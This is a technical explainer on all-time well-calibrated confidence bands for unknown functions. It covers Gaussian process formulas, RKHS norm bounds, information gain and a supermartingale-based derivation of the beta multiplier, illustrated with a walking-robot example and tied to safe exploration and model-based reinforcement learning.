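# Well-calibrated statistical models of unknown functions: all-time confidence sets and their use in exploration and safe learning

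## Predicting an unknown function and the error of the prediction

A well-calibrated statistical model of an unknown function gives a prediction for every input, with a margin of error that holds with a stated probability. Researchers use such models when a program chooses its own experiments, such as when it tunes a machine or learns how a robot responds to its motors. A model is all-time well-calibrated if, with the stated probability, its margins hold simultaneously at every input and every moment of learning.

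A walking robot has one adjustable setting, $x$, and $f^*(x)$ is its gain in speed over the factory gait, in decimetres per second. Trials are slow and wear out the joints, so the robot gets few of them, and a program has to choose each new setting using the results so far. Suppose the robot has tried $x=0$ and $x=2$ and measured gains of 1.0 and 0.6. A smooth curve fitted to these results may well peak close to $x=0$, and a program that always tries the peak will then keep testing settings close to one it has already tested. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, call this rule "too greedy too soon" and note that it tends to get stuck in shallow local optima. Whether $x=1$ is worth trying depends on how wrong the curve could be there, which the curve alone does not show.

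The same problem comes up when the unknown function is the robot's whole dynamics. The input is then the robot's current state and a motor command, and the output is the next state. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, study a program that runs a controller for one episode, refits its model to the recorded data and uses the refitted model to plan the next episode. Planning on the predicted dynamics alone is vulnerable to model bias, because errors in the prediction carry over into the plan. Flynn and Reeb (2024), in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, mention other uses of error bounds, including rules for when to stop sampling and safety guarantees.

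### Fixed and adaptive inputs

The observation model is

$$y_i = f^*(x_i) + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $y_i$ the measured output and $\varepsilon_i$ noise that averages to zero (a foot slips, the timing is slightly off). The function $f^*$ does not change between trials.

How the inputs are chosen matters a lot. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, distinguish an offline setting, in which the inputs are independent of the noise, from an online one, in which each input may depend on everything observed before it. The robot's search is online, or adaptive, whereas a list of settings drawn up before the first trial would be offline.

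Choosing inputs adaptively, based on earlier measurements, can bias an average even when each measurement is unbiased. Suppose a setting has a true gain of 0 and each measurement is off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. If the program always takes two measurements, their expected average is 0. If it takes the second only when the first is $+1$, the average is $-1$ with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4, and $+1$ with probability 1/4, so its expected value is $-0.25$. The bias arises because a low first measurement is never followed by a second that could offset it. An error bound for adaptive inputs has to allow for such effects, so the known general bounds are wider than those for fixed inputs.

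### The Gaussian process formulas

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its covariance function, the kernel $k(x,x')$, sets how strongly the values at $x$ and $x'$ vary together. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give the distribution of the function after $n$ noisy observations. With a prior mean of zero, its mean and variance at an input $x$ are

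$$\mu_n(x) = k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \lambda^2 I)^{-1} y_n ,$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \lambda^2 I)^{-1} k_n(x) .$$

Here

- $y_n$ is the column of the $n$ measured outputs;
- $K_n$ is the $n \times n$ kernel matrix, which holds the kernel value for every pair of inputs tried so far;
- $k_n(x)$ is the column of kernel values between the new input $x$ and each of those inputs;
- $\lambda^2$ is the noise variance entered in the formulas, and $I$ is the identity matrix;
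- $k(x,x)$ is the variance at $x$ before any data.

The mean prediction $\mu_n(x)$ is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the variance is the prior variance minus the part explained by the data.

For the robot, take the kernel $k(x,x') = \exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$ and $\lambda^2 = 0.1$, and predict at $x=1$. The kernel value between the two tried settings is $e^{-2} = 0.135$, and between $x=1$ and either of them it is $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$. Since $x=1$ lies halfway, both measurements get the same weight $w$, which solves $(1 + 0.1 + 0.135)\,w = 0.607$. That gives $w = 0.491$, and then

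$$\mu_2(1) = 0.491 \times 1.0 + 0.491 \times 0.6 = 0.79 ,$$

$$\sigma_2^2(1) = 1 - 2 \times 0.491 \times 0.607 = 0.40 , \qquad \sigma_2(1) = 0.64 .$$

At $x=0$, which has already been measured, the same formulas give a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.30. At $x=5$, far from both trials, the mean is almost 0 and the standard deviation almost 1, as in the prior. The mean is highest near $x=0.2$, so the greedy rule would nearly repeat the first trial.

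The variance formula does not contain the measurements $y_n$. If the robot had measured 10 and $-10$, $\sigma_2(1)$ would still be 0.64. With the kernel and $\lambda^2$ fixed, the uncertainty depends only on the locations of the trials, so surprising results do not increase it. A badly chosen kernel can therefore give a low uncertainty for a prediction that is wrong.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

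The standard deviation $\sigma_n(x)$ measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about $f^*(x)$ itself. The noise in each measurement is aleatoric uncertainty. Both contribute to uncertainty about the next measurement. Kanagawa and colleagues prove that the variance of a new observation at an untried input is the posterior variance plus the noise variance. At $x=1$, this variance is $0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50$, so the standard deviation is 0.71.

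Further trials at $x=1$ reduce the uncertainty about $f^*(1)$ but not the noise. One more trial cuts $\sigma(1)$ from 0.64 to 0.28, ten cut it to 0.10, and a hundred cut it to 0.03. Over the same hundred trials, the standard deviation of the next measurement falls only from 0.71 to 0.318, and it can never fall below 0.316, the standard deviation of the noise. A program that explores wherever its measurements vary most could therefore use all its trials on a setting whose average it has already estimated accurately. The confidence bands used for exploration and safety multiply $\sigma_n(x)$ by a number, beta, and are bands for $f^*(x)$, not for the next measurement.

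### Kernels and the norm bound B

A kernel also defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The building blocks are the functions $k(\cdot,x_i)$, which for the robot's kernel are smooth bumps centred at $x_i$. The space contains all finite weighted sums $f = \sum_i a_i k(\cdot, x_i)$ and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a finite sum is

$$\lVert f \rVert_k^2 = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i,x_j) .$$

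The norm grows when a function gets larger and also when it gets rougher. For the linear kernel $k(x,x')=xx'$, the space consists of the straight lines through the origin, and the norm of $f(x)=wx$ is its steepness $|w|$. For the robot's kernel, the norm is larger when the same change in value happens over a shorter distance. The lowest-norm function that equals $+1$ at one setting and $-1$ at another has norm 1.5 if the settings are 2 apart, 4.1 if they are 0.5 apart, and 20 if they are 0.1 apart.

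The norm bound $B$ is an assumed upper limit on $\lVert f^* \rVert_k$. Assuming $B=2$ for the robot rules out a gain that flips from $+1$ to $-1$ within half a unit of the gait setting. A finite set of trials cannot confirm the bound, because the function could change abruptly between the tested settings.

Besides the linear kernel, the most common kernels in the literature are the squared exponential and the Matérn kernels. The squared exponential kernel is the robot's kernel with an adjustable length scale $\ell$ in place of 1, and every function in its RKHS is infinitely differentiable. The Matérn kernels have a parameter $\nu$ that sets the smoothness. At $\nu = 1/2$ the kernel is $\exp(-\lVert x-x' \rVert/\ell)$, and as $\nu$ grows the kernel approaches the squared exponential. For inputs only 0.1 apart, with $\ell=1$, the correlation is 0.995 under the squared exponential and 0.905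 under the Matérn kernel with $\nu=1/2$, so the Matérn kernel allows much more jagged functions.

### The noise level R and the regulariser

Most guarantees do not need Gaussian noise. They need noise that is $R$-sub-Gaussian, meaning that for every real number $\eta$

$$\mathbb{E}[\exp(\eta\,\varepsilon_i)] \le \exp(\eta^2 R^2/2) .$$

This condition means that large errors are no more common than the tails of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$ would allow. Gaussian noise with that standard deviation satisfies it, and so does the $\pm 1$ coin-flip noise from the earlier example, with $R=1$. A speed sensor that occasionally returns a wildly wrong value may not satisfy it for any useful $R$. When the inputs are chosen adaptively, the condition has to hold given the past, which is how Flynn and Reeb state it.

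The regulariser $\lambda^2$ need not equal $R^2$. The mean $\mu_n$ is also the solution of a problem with no probability in it, kernel ridge regression, which looks for the function in the RKHS that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2 + \lambda^2 \lVert f \rVert_k^2 .$$

In this view, $\lambda^2$ is the weight on the penalty for roughness. Raising $\lambda^2$ from 0.1 to 1 in the robot example lowers the prediction at $x=1$ from 0.79 to 0.45 and raises $\sigma_2(1)$ from 0.64 to 0.81. The user can choose $\lambda$ freely, but $B$ and $R$ are assumptions about the world that may be false.

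### Information gain

Information gain measures how much a set of trials can reveal about the function. For given inputs it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + K_n/\lambda^2) ,$$

and $\gamma_n$ is its maximum over all choices of $n$ inputs. If the Gaussian process model is right and $\lambda^2$ is the true noise variance, this is the mutual information between the function and the measurements. Srinivas and colleagues also write it as a sum over the trials in the order they happen,

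$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1 + \sigma_{i-1}^2(x_i)/\lambda^2\right) ,$$

so a trial contributes a lot where the epistemic uncertainty is large compared with the noise. The robot's first trial is worth 1.20 in these units. The second, at a distance of 2, adds 1.19. Had the second trial repeated the first setting, it would have added only 0.32.

How fast $\gamma_n$ grows depends on the kernel, which determines how much is left to learn after many trials. The table gives the growth for inputs in a bounded region of $d$ dimensions, with $\lambda$ fixed and constant factors left out. The rate for the linear kernel comes from Srinivas and colleagues. *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026) gives the other two rates and proves that they cannot be improved beyond constant factors.

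| Kernel | Functions in its RKHS | Growth of $\gamma_n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear functions | $d \log n$ |
| Squared exponential | Infinitely differentiable functions | $(\log n)^{d+1} / (\log\log n)^d$ |
| Matérn, smoothness $\nu$ | Functions of smoothness $\nu + d/2$ | $n^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ |

With a Matérn kernel of $\nu = 5/2$, going from 100 trials to 10,000 multiplies $\gamma_n$ by roughly 2 if there is one setting to tune, and by nearly 8 if there are four. The first bounds were far more pessimistic. For four settings, Srinivas and colleagues had an exponent of 0.8, while the sharp exponent is 0.44. The definition of $\gamma_n$ also differs between papers, which matters when comparing their formulas. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave out the factor of one half, as do Janz and colleagues, so their quantity is twice as large.

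### A genuine prior, or a computing device

The formulas for $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ admit two readings, and the mathematics of the error bound differs between them.

In the Bayesian reading, $f^*$ is a random draw from the Gaussian process prior. Given the data, $f^*(1)$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.79 and standard deviation 0.64, and it lies between $-0.46$ and 2.03 with probability 95%. This still holds when the inputs are chosen adaptively, because the inputs are known once the data are given. But the probability is an average over the functions that the prior might have produced, and it depends on having the right prior and the right noise variance.

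In the fixed-function reading, $f^*$ is a fixed member of the RKHS with norm at most $B$, and only the noise (with any randomness in the choice of inputs) is random. The Gaussian process is then, in Hu and Simchi-Levi's words, "only a surrogate", used to compute $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$, and the 95% interval is no longer justified. For example, suppose the true function is a single bump of height 5 at $x=1$, which has norm 5, and the robot measures it without noise at 0 and 2. Both readings are 3.03 and the prediction at $x=1$ is 2.98, which is too low by 2.02. That error is 3.2 times $\sigma_2(1)$, outside the usual 1.96. Doubling the bump's height would double the error and leave $\sigma_2(1)$ unchanged, so the multiplier on $\sigma_n$ has to grow with $B$.

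For the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, neither reading contains the other. Their RKHSs are infinite-dimensional, so a draw from the Gaussian process falls outside the RKHS with probability one, because it is rougher than the functions in that space. Kanagawa and colleagues review results showing, though, that under suitable conditions the draws belong to a slightly larger RKHS. Still, a bound proved for draws from the prior is not a bound for every function of norm at most $B$, nor is a bound for those functions a bound for draws from the prior. Srinivas and colleagues prove a bound of each kind. Their multiplier for the fixed-function case contains $B$ and $\gamma_n$, neither of which appears in their Bayesian multipliers.

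Neural networks can replace the Gaussian process. An ensemble trains several networks on the same task and uses the disagreement between their predictions as $\sigma_n(x)$. A Bayesian neural network places a probability distribution over the weights of one network and uses the spread of predictions under that distribution as $\sigma_n(x)$.

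## What an all-time well-calibrated model promises

The term "all-time well-calibrated" describes a model's confidence band, which is the mean prediction plus or minus beta times the epistemic uncertainty. The term comes from research on learning dynamics, where the input $z$ is a state and a motor command. The next state is a vector of $d$ coordinates, such as joint angles and speeds, and each coordinate has its own band.

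### The definition in two forms

Recent papers credit the definition to Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation*, and they write it in two ways. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, start from sets of functions. The plausible set after $n$ episodes is

$$\mathcal{M}_n(\delta) = \{ f : |\mu_{n,j}(z) - f_j(z)| \le \beta_n(\delta)\,\sigma_{n,j}(z) \ \text{ for all } z \text{ and all } j \} ,$$

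where $j$ numbers the output coordinates and $\delta$ is the failure probability. The sequence of sets is an all-time well-calibrated model of $f^*$ if

$$\Pr\Big( f^* \in \bigcap_{n \ge 0} \mathcal{M}_n(\delta) \Big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

In their 2023 paper on active exploration, Sukhija and colleagues use triples $(\mu_n, \sigma_n, \beta_n(\delta))$ and require

$$\Pr\big( \forall z,\ \forall j,\ \forall n : |\mu_{n,j}(z) - f^*_j(z)| \le \beta_n(\delta)\,\sigma_{n,j}(z) \big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

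The two forms are equivalent. The function $f^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}_n(\delta)$ exactly when the inequality holds for every $z$ and $j$, and it belongs to the intersection when the inequality also holds for every $n$. A program stores the triples, while a planner can search the sets for the most or least favourable function.

The probability of at least $1-\delta$ applies to all inputs, coordinates and episodes jointly. If 1,000 copies of a robot each learn from scratch with their own noise and $\delta = 0.05$, then in at least 950 of them, on average, the band contains $f^*$ at every input, in every coordinate and after every episode. In the other copies, the band may miss $f^*$ somewhere, and the definition does not limit by how much.

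The multiplier $\beta_n$ may depend on $n$ and $\delta$ but not on $z$. If $\sigma_n$ is ten times too small at one input, $\beta_n$ may have to be ten times larger everywhere. The guarantee also covers $n=0$, so the band must contain $f^*$ before any data arrive. For a Gaussian process with prior mean zero, $\beta_0 = B$ is enough, because a function of norm at most $B$ satisfies $|f(z)| \le B\sqrt{k(z,z)}$ at every input.

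The plausible set is larger than it needs to be because it only restricts a function's value at each input separately. It contains functions that jump from the top of the band to the bottom between neighbouring inputs, even where the norm bound $B$ rules out such jumps for $f^*$.

### Dividing delta over the outputs

Rothfuss and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian process to each coordinate of the next state. If the model for coordinate $j$ fails with probability at most $\delta_j$, the probability that at least one model fails is at most the sum of the $\delta_j$, whether or not the failures are independent. Allowing each of the $d$ models a failure probability of $\delta/d$ therefore keeps the total at most $\delta$. The shares can also be unequal, for example with a smaller share for a coordinate that matters more for safety.

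The simulated systems in the 2023 experiments of Sukhija and colleagues have up to 58 state coordinates. If 58 independent bands each held with probability 95%, all would hold together in only 5% of runs. Dividing the allowed failure probability $\delta = 0.05$ equally among the coordinates gives each a share of 0.00086. Because Gaussian tails fall off quickly, this raises the multiplier for a single Gaussian interval only from 1.96 to 3.33. If the failures were known to be independent, each share would rise only to 0.00088.

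### From bandits to dynamics models

Bands of this kind were already used in Gaussian process bandits, problems in which a program repeatedly picks an input and observes a noisy reward. Srinivas and colleagues proved a bound for fixed functions of bounded norm that holds for all inputs and all rounds simultaneously, with a single probability. The unknown function there is the reward function, which has a single output.

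Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, apply the condition to dynamics. They assume that one sequence $\beta_t$ makes the inequality hold "jointly for all" episodes, states and actions, in every coordinate, and they also define the plausible set. They call such a model "calibrated", and the later definition adds only a new name.

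The contribution of Rothfuss and colleagues is narrower than the citations suggest. They work offline, using a fixed dataset to find a lower bound on how well a controller will perform before anyone runs it. The assumption in their main text therefore covers all inputs and all coordinates for one dataset, with no "for all $n$", and writes $\beta_n(\delta)$ as an explicit function of $\delta$. Sukhija and colleagues include "for all $n$" in the version they published later in 2023, but cite Rothfuss and colleagues for the whole definition. The joint statement over time is easier to find in the 2020 paper.

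For Gaussian processes, the condition can be proved when the unknown function has bounded norm. Rothfuss and colleagues derive a suitable $\beta_n(\delta)$ from a bandit result by Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017). For neural networks, the condition is still an assumption. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) make it in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, where they study a controller that has to respect a safety constraint while an opponent also influences the system, such as a car merging into a lane whose drivers may refuse to yield. They call the assumption crucial because the epistemic uncertainty of a badly calibrated model "does not provably guide exploration". Their inequality for episode $t$ combines $\beta_t$ with $\mu_{t-1}$ and $\sigma_{t-1}$, so it differs from the original condition only in its indexing.

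### Why repeated looks cost something

An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value with probability 95% at one moment fixed in advance. Suppose the walking robot repeats a single gait setting, the noise is Gaussian with known standard deviation $R$, and after each measurement a program computes the interval "average plus or minus $1.96\,R/\sqrt{n}$", where $n$ is the number of measurements so far. Each interval alone misses the true value 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one has missed it grows with $n$. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classical table of this effect in 1969. The values for Gaussian data are as follows.

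| Number of looks | Chance that some interval has missed the true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The growth is slower than for independent intervals, because successive averages share most of their data, but it never stops. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the error of the average, in units of $R/\sqrt{n}$, exceeds any fixed number at some $n$ with probability one. Any constant multiplier therefore fails eventually, so $\beta_n$ has to grow with $n$.

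One simple remedy is to divide the failure probability among the looks. If the $n$-th interval gets the share $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, the shares add up to $\delta$ over an unlimited number of looks. With $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier is 2.2 at the first look, 3.6 at the tenth, 4.7 at the hundredth and 5.5 at the thousandth. The interval still shrinks, since its half-width is the multiplier times $R/\sqrt{n}$. At the hundredth look the half-width is $0.47R$, against $0.20R$ for the ordinary interval, so protection at all times makes the interval 2.4 times as wide there.

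The position of a few words in a paper's assumptions can determine whether a coverage guarantee applies to all times jointly or only to each time individually. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024), which tracks the best-performing forecasting models as data arrive, puts the time quantifier inside the probability and calls this "a much stronger requirement" than separate coverage at each time. *Adversarial Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2023) states its assumption "for all" components and times before giving the probability $1-\delta$. Read literally, with $\delta = 0.05$, this allows a 5% chance of failure in each of 100 rounds. If those failures were independent, more than 99% of runs would contain at least one.

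### Stopping rules and chosen inputs

A learner that reacts to its data needs the joint statement. Suppose an engineer tests a setting whose true gain is zero, and stops as soon as the ordinary 95% interval excludes zero or after 100 measurements, whichever comes first. The final interval excludes the true value in 37% of such tests. This way of stopping is not unusual, since people often measure one step at a time so that they can stop when the result looks clear.

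An all-time band avoids this problem. If $f^*$ lies in all the sets, it lies in the one at which the engineer stops, whatever the stopping rule. Conversely, a guarantee that holds under every stopping rule is an all-time guarantee. For a fixed $f^*$, one such rule is to stop at the first moment the band excludes $f^*$, although nobody could follow it without knowing $f^*$. Since the guarantee holds under this rule too, it limits the probability that the band ever excludes $f^*$.

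Choosing inputs causes a similar problem across the input space. Suppose 20 settings all have a true gain of zero, and each is measured once. Each interval of plus or minus $1.96R$ contains the true gain with probability 95%. But a program that picks the setting with the best result picks the one with the most favourable noise, and the interval there excludes the true gain in 40% of cases. Requiring the band to hold at all inputs simultaneously solves this problem, because the band then holds at whichever input the program picks.

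When $f^*$ describes a robot's dynamics, the learner cannot pick its inputs directly. It picks a controller, and the states the robot visits depend on $f^*$ and on the noise. A proof about the controller therefore needs the band to hold at states that can't be listed beforehand. Curi and colleagues build their optimistic trajectories one step at a time, so their model only has to be well-calibrated for one-step predictions, and they don't need separate bands for whole trajectories.

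### Intersecting the sets from successive times

Since $\beta_n$ grows, the band at an input far from the new data can widen from one episode to the next. A program can prevent this by keeping all the earlier restrictions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) defines its plausible set after $n$ episodes this way, as the intersection of the sets from episodes 0 to $n$. Taking the intersection does not increase the failure probability, because the definition already guarantees that $f^*$ belongs to all the sets simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$.

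The intersection is again a band, running at each input from the highest lower limit so far to the lowest upper limit so far. After the robot's two trials at $x=0$ and $x=2$, the prediction at $x=1$ was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.64. With $\beta_2 = 2$ for illustration, the band there runs from $-0.49$ to 2.06. If a third trial, at $x=1$, measures 1.5, the mean there rises to 1.36 and the standard deviation falls to 0.28. With $\beta_3 = 3$, the new band runs from 0.51 to 2.21. The intersection runs from 0.51 to 2.06, keeping the upper limit of the earlier band because it is lower.

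Intersecting intervals is dangerous when they are valid only one at a time. In the repeated-looks example, the intersection of 100 ordinary intervals excludes the true value with probability 37%, and no later data can restore it. A program that used only the latest interval would often recover.

Intersections also provide a check of the assumptions. If the lower limit rises above the upper limit at some input, either the unlucky event of probability $\delta$ has happened or one of the assumptions behind beta is false, such as the norm bound or the noise level. Passing the check does not show that the assumptions hold, because a band can exclude $f^*$ for a long time without the limits crossing.

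### Other meanings of "calibrated"

In most of statistics and machine learning, "calibrated" describes a property that holds on average. The main variants differ in what they cover and what they average over.

| Meaning | What the statement covers | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| All-time well-calibrated | $f^*$ at all inputs, coordinates and times together | Repetitions of the whole learning process |
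| Frequency calibration | Observed outcomes | Forecasts that state the same probability |
| Marginal coverage | The next observed outcome | Datasets and new inputs |
| Coverage within a group | $f^*(x)$ | Inputs drawn at random from the group |

In everyday use, calibration means frequency calibration. *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning* (2019) describes this as the requirement that events a forecaster gives a probability of, say, 30% should happen 30% of the time. Marginal coverage is the usual aim of conformal prediction, which builds intervals from the errors on held-out data. This method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. The assumption generally fails when a robot chooses each setting based on earlier results.

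A model can have perfect frequency calibration and still fail the all-time condition for every beta. Suppose the true gain is $+1$ at half of the robot's settings and $-1$ at the other half, without noise. A model that forecasts "$+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability" at every setting is right on average over randomly drawn settings. But it treats all the variation as aleatoric, so its mean and epistemic uncertainty are both 0. The band is therefore a single line at zero for every beta, and $f^*$ lies outside it at every input.

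Average coverage can also hide failures in a small region. If a band contains $f^*$ at 95% of settings and misses it at the remaining 5%, tests at randomly drawn settings will confirm 95% coverage, even though $f^*$ is never in the plausible set. If the robot falls over at those 5% of settings, the band is wrong where safety is at stake. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the same point about learned simulators, whose good overall calibration does not guarantee good calibration in rare, safety-critical subgroups.

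It is just as easy to build a model that satisfies the all-time condition but fails other kinds of calibration. If every gain lies between $-2$ and 2, a model that always reports a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a beta of 2 satisfies the all-time condition with probability one. But if the true gain is 1 at every setting, the model's Gaussian 50% interval, plus or minus 0.67, contains the gain nowhere and its 95% interval contains it everywhere, so neither has the right frequency. An all-time band can also fail marginal coverage, because it is a band for $f^*$ and leaves out the noise. After a hundred further trials at $x=1$, the robot's standard deviation there is 0.03. With a beta of 3, the band would contain only about 23% of new measurements, though it could still be a valid band for $f^*(1)$.

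Some authors use separate words for the two ideas. In *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025), a classifier's set of predictions is "valid" if it contains the true class probabilities at every input, and "calibrated" if some combination of its members is calibrated. Every valid set is calibrated, because the true probabilities are themselves calibrated, so failing a calibration test disproves validity. Passing does not establish it, since a calibrated set need not be valid. The sets in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) fall between the two ideas. They cover the true probabilities themselves, as an epistemic band should, but only on average over a group of inputs. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses "well-calibrated" more strictly, for a model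 whose set of possible next states includes the true one with no probability of failure.

Researchers disagree about whether recalibration can make neural networks satisfy the all-time condition. Curi and colleagues write that networks are not calibrated in general, but that recalibration on held-out data can make them satisfy it. Rothfuss and colleagues also recalibrate their networks, but state that this does not formally guarantee the condition. Rothfuss and colleagues are right, because recalibration adjusts average frequencies, which are weak evidence about the whole band, as the examples above show. Their experiments are still encouraging. In three simulated control tasks with five random seeds each, the lower bounds they computed from recalibrated networks never exceeded the true performance. This is evidence about the performance bounds, which can be correct even when the band misses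 $f^*$ at inputs that hardly affect performance.

### A valid band can be useless

The model that always predicts a value "between $-2$ and 2" satisfies the definition but never learns anything. More generally, if $\sigma_n$ is positive everywhere and $f^*$ is bounded, a large enough $\beta_n$ often trivially satisfies the condition. For the model to be useful, $\beta_n\sigma_n$ must also shrink as data come in.

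Rothfuss and colleagues show how a wide band loosens a performance guarantee. Their lower bound on a controller's performance assumes the worst transition in the band at every step, so errors build up over an episode. In their worst-case analysis, the gap between the bound and the true performance contains beta up to the power $T$, the number of steps, so doubling beta could multiply the gap by as much as $2^T$. The gap they measured grew much more slowly with episode length. Even so, in a simple navigation task with fewer than about 150 data points, the bounds were correct but far below the true performance, because the worst-case transitions sometimes led the simulated agent out of the region covered by the data, where the band was even wider.

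Whether the band shrinks depends on how hard the function is to learn. Sukhija and colleagues measure this by the largest possible sum of squared epistemic uncertainties at the inputs visited in $N$ episodes. If the sum grows more slowly than $N$, the uncertainty goes to zero. But $\beta_n$ grows, and for Gaussian processes the $\beta_n$ used in *SOMBRL* grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$, where $\gamma_n$ is the information gain. The root-mean-square uncertainty at the inputs tried is at most of order $\sqrt{\gamma_n/n}$, so the typical half-width is at most of order $\gamma_n/\sqrt{n}$.

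For a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$ and one setting to tune, going from 100 trials to 10,000 divides this estimate by 4.6. With four settings, the same increase reduces it by only 23%. With six, the estimate goes up, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the band will ever narrow.

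## Computing beta for a Gaussian process when the kernel and norm bound are known

If $f^*$ has norm at most $B$ in the RKHS of a known kernel, and the noise is $R$-sub-Gaussian given the past, the following multiplier makes a Gaussian process all-time well-calibrated:

$$\beta_n(\delta) = B + \frac{R}{\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta) + \ln\det(I + K_n/\lambda^2)} .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error $|\mu_n(x)-f^*(x)|$ is at most $\beta_n(\delta)\,\sigma_n(x)$ for every input $x$ and every $n$. The inputs chosen for measurement may depend on all earlier measurements. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (Durand, Maillard and Pineau, 2017) proves the bound in this form, with $\lambda$ in place of the $\lambda^2$ used here. The log determinant is twice the information gain of the inputs tried so far, so a program can compute $\beta_n$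 from its own data.

### Splitting the error into bias and noise

Write $\phi(x)$ for the function $k(\cdot,x)$, treated as a vector in the RKHS. Every function $f$ in the space then satisfies $f(x)=\langle f,\phi(x)\rangle$. Define

$$A_n = \lambda^2 I + \sum_{i=1}^n \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top , \qquad S_n = \sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i\,\phi(x_i) .$$

$A_n$ grows with every trial, and $S_n$ collects the noise. Substituting $y_i=f^*(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$ into the formula for the mean gives

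$$\mu_n(x)-f^*(x) = \langle \phi(x), A_n^{-1}S_n\rangle - \lambda^2\langle \phi(x), A_n^{-1}f^*\rangle .$$

The second term is the bias, which would remain even without noise because the regulariser pulls the prediction towards zero. The same algebra gives $\sigma_n(x) = \lambda\,\lVert A_n^{-1/2}\phi(x)\rVert$, which is how the epistemic uncertainty enters the bound.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the bias by $\lambda^2\,\lVert A_n^{-1/2}\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert A_n^{-1/2}f^*\rVert$. The first norm equals $\sigma_n(x)/\lambda$, and the second is at most $B/\lambda$ because $A_n \succeq \lambda^2 I$. The bias is therefore at most $B\,\sigma_n(x)$.

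The same inequality bounds the noise term by $\frac{\sigma_n(x)}{\lambda}\lVert A_n^{-1/2}S_n\rVert$. The norm in this expression does not depend on $x$, so bounding it once bounds the noise term at all inputs simultaneously, even if there are infinitely many. It is usually called a self-normalised sum, because the inputs that make $S_n$ large also make $A_n$ large.

### Controlling the noise at all times

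Choose any function $g$ before the first trial and define

$$M_n(g) = \exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i)\,\varepsilon_i - \frac{R^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i)^2\Big), \qquad M_0(g)=1 .$$

The program chooses $x_i$ before the noise $\varepsilon_i$ occurs, so $g(x_i)$ is already a known number by then. The sub-Gaussian condition with $\eta=g(x_i)$ then implies that each trial multiplies $M_n(g)$ by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1. A process with this property, such as a gambler's capital in a fair or unfavourable game, is called a supermartingale. The argument assumes nothing else about how the program chooses its inputs, so it holds for any adaptive rule.

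By Ville's inequality, a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. For example, suppose a gambler starts with 1 euro, makes only bets that don't favor her, cannot go into debt and stops on reaching 20 euros. Her expected capital when she stops is at most 1 euro, so she can reach 20 euros with probability at most 1/20. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for a single time fixed in advance, so at this step the bound does not have to be loosened to cover all times.

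A single $g$ is not enough, because $M_n(g)$ becomes large only if the noise happens to follow that particular function. The proof therefore averages $M_n(g)$ over random functions $g$, drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel $k/(R^2\lambda^2)$. An average of supermartingales is again a supermartingale, and here the integral has a closed form:

$$M_n = \det(I+K_n/\lambda^2)^{-1/2}\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{2R^2}\lVert A_n^{-1/2}S_n\rVert^2\Big) .$$

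By Ville's inequality, $M_n$ stays below $1/\delta$ at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\lVert A_n^{-1/2}S_n\rVert \le R\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\det(I+K_n/\lambda^2)} ,$$

and adding the bias gives $\beta_n$. The log determinant is the cost of averaging. The gambler has spread her euro over many bets, and only a few of them pay off.

This step uses the Gaussian process only for averaging, and the argument does not assume that $f^*$ was drawn from it. The appendix of Durand and colleagues contains two slips that do not affect the theorem: the variance of the random functions lacks the factor $1/R^2$, and one line for the log determinant has an extra factor of one half.

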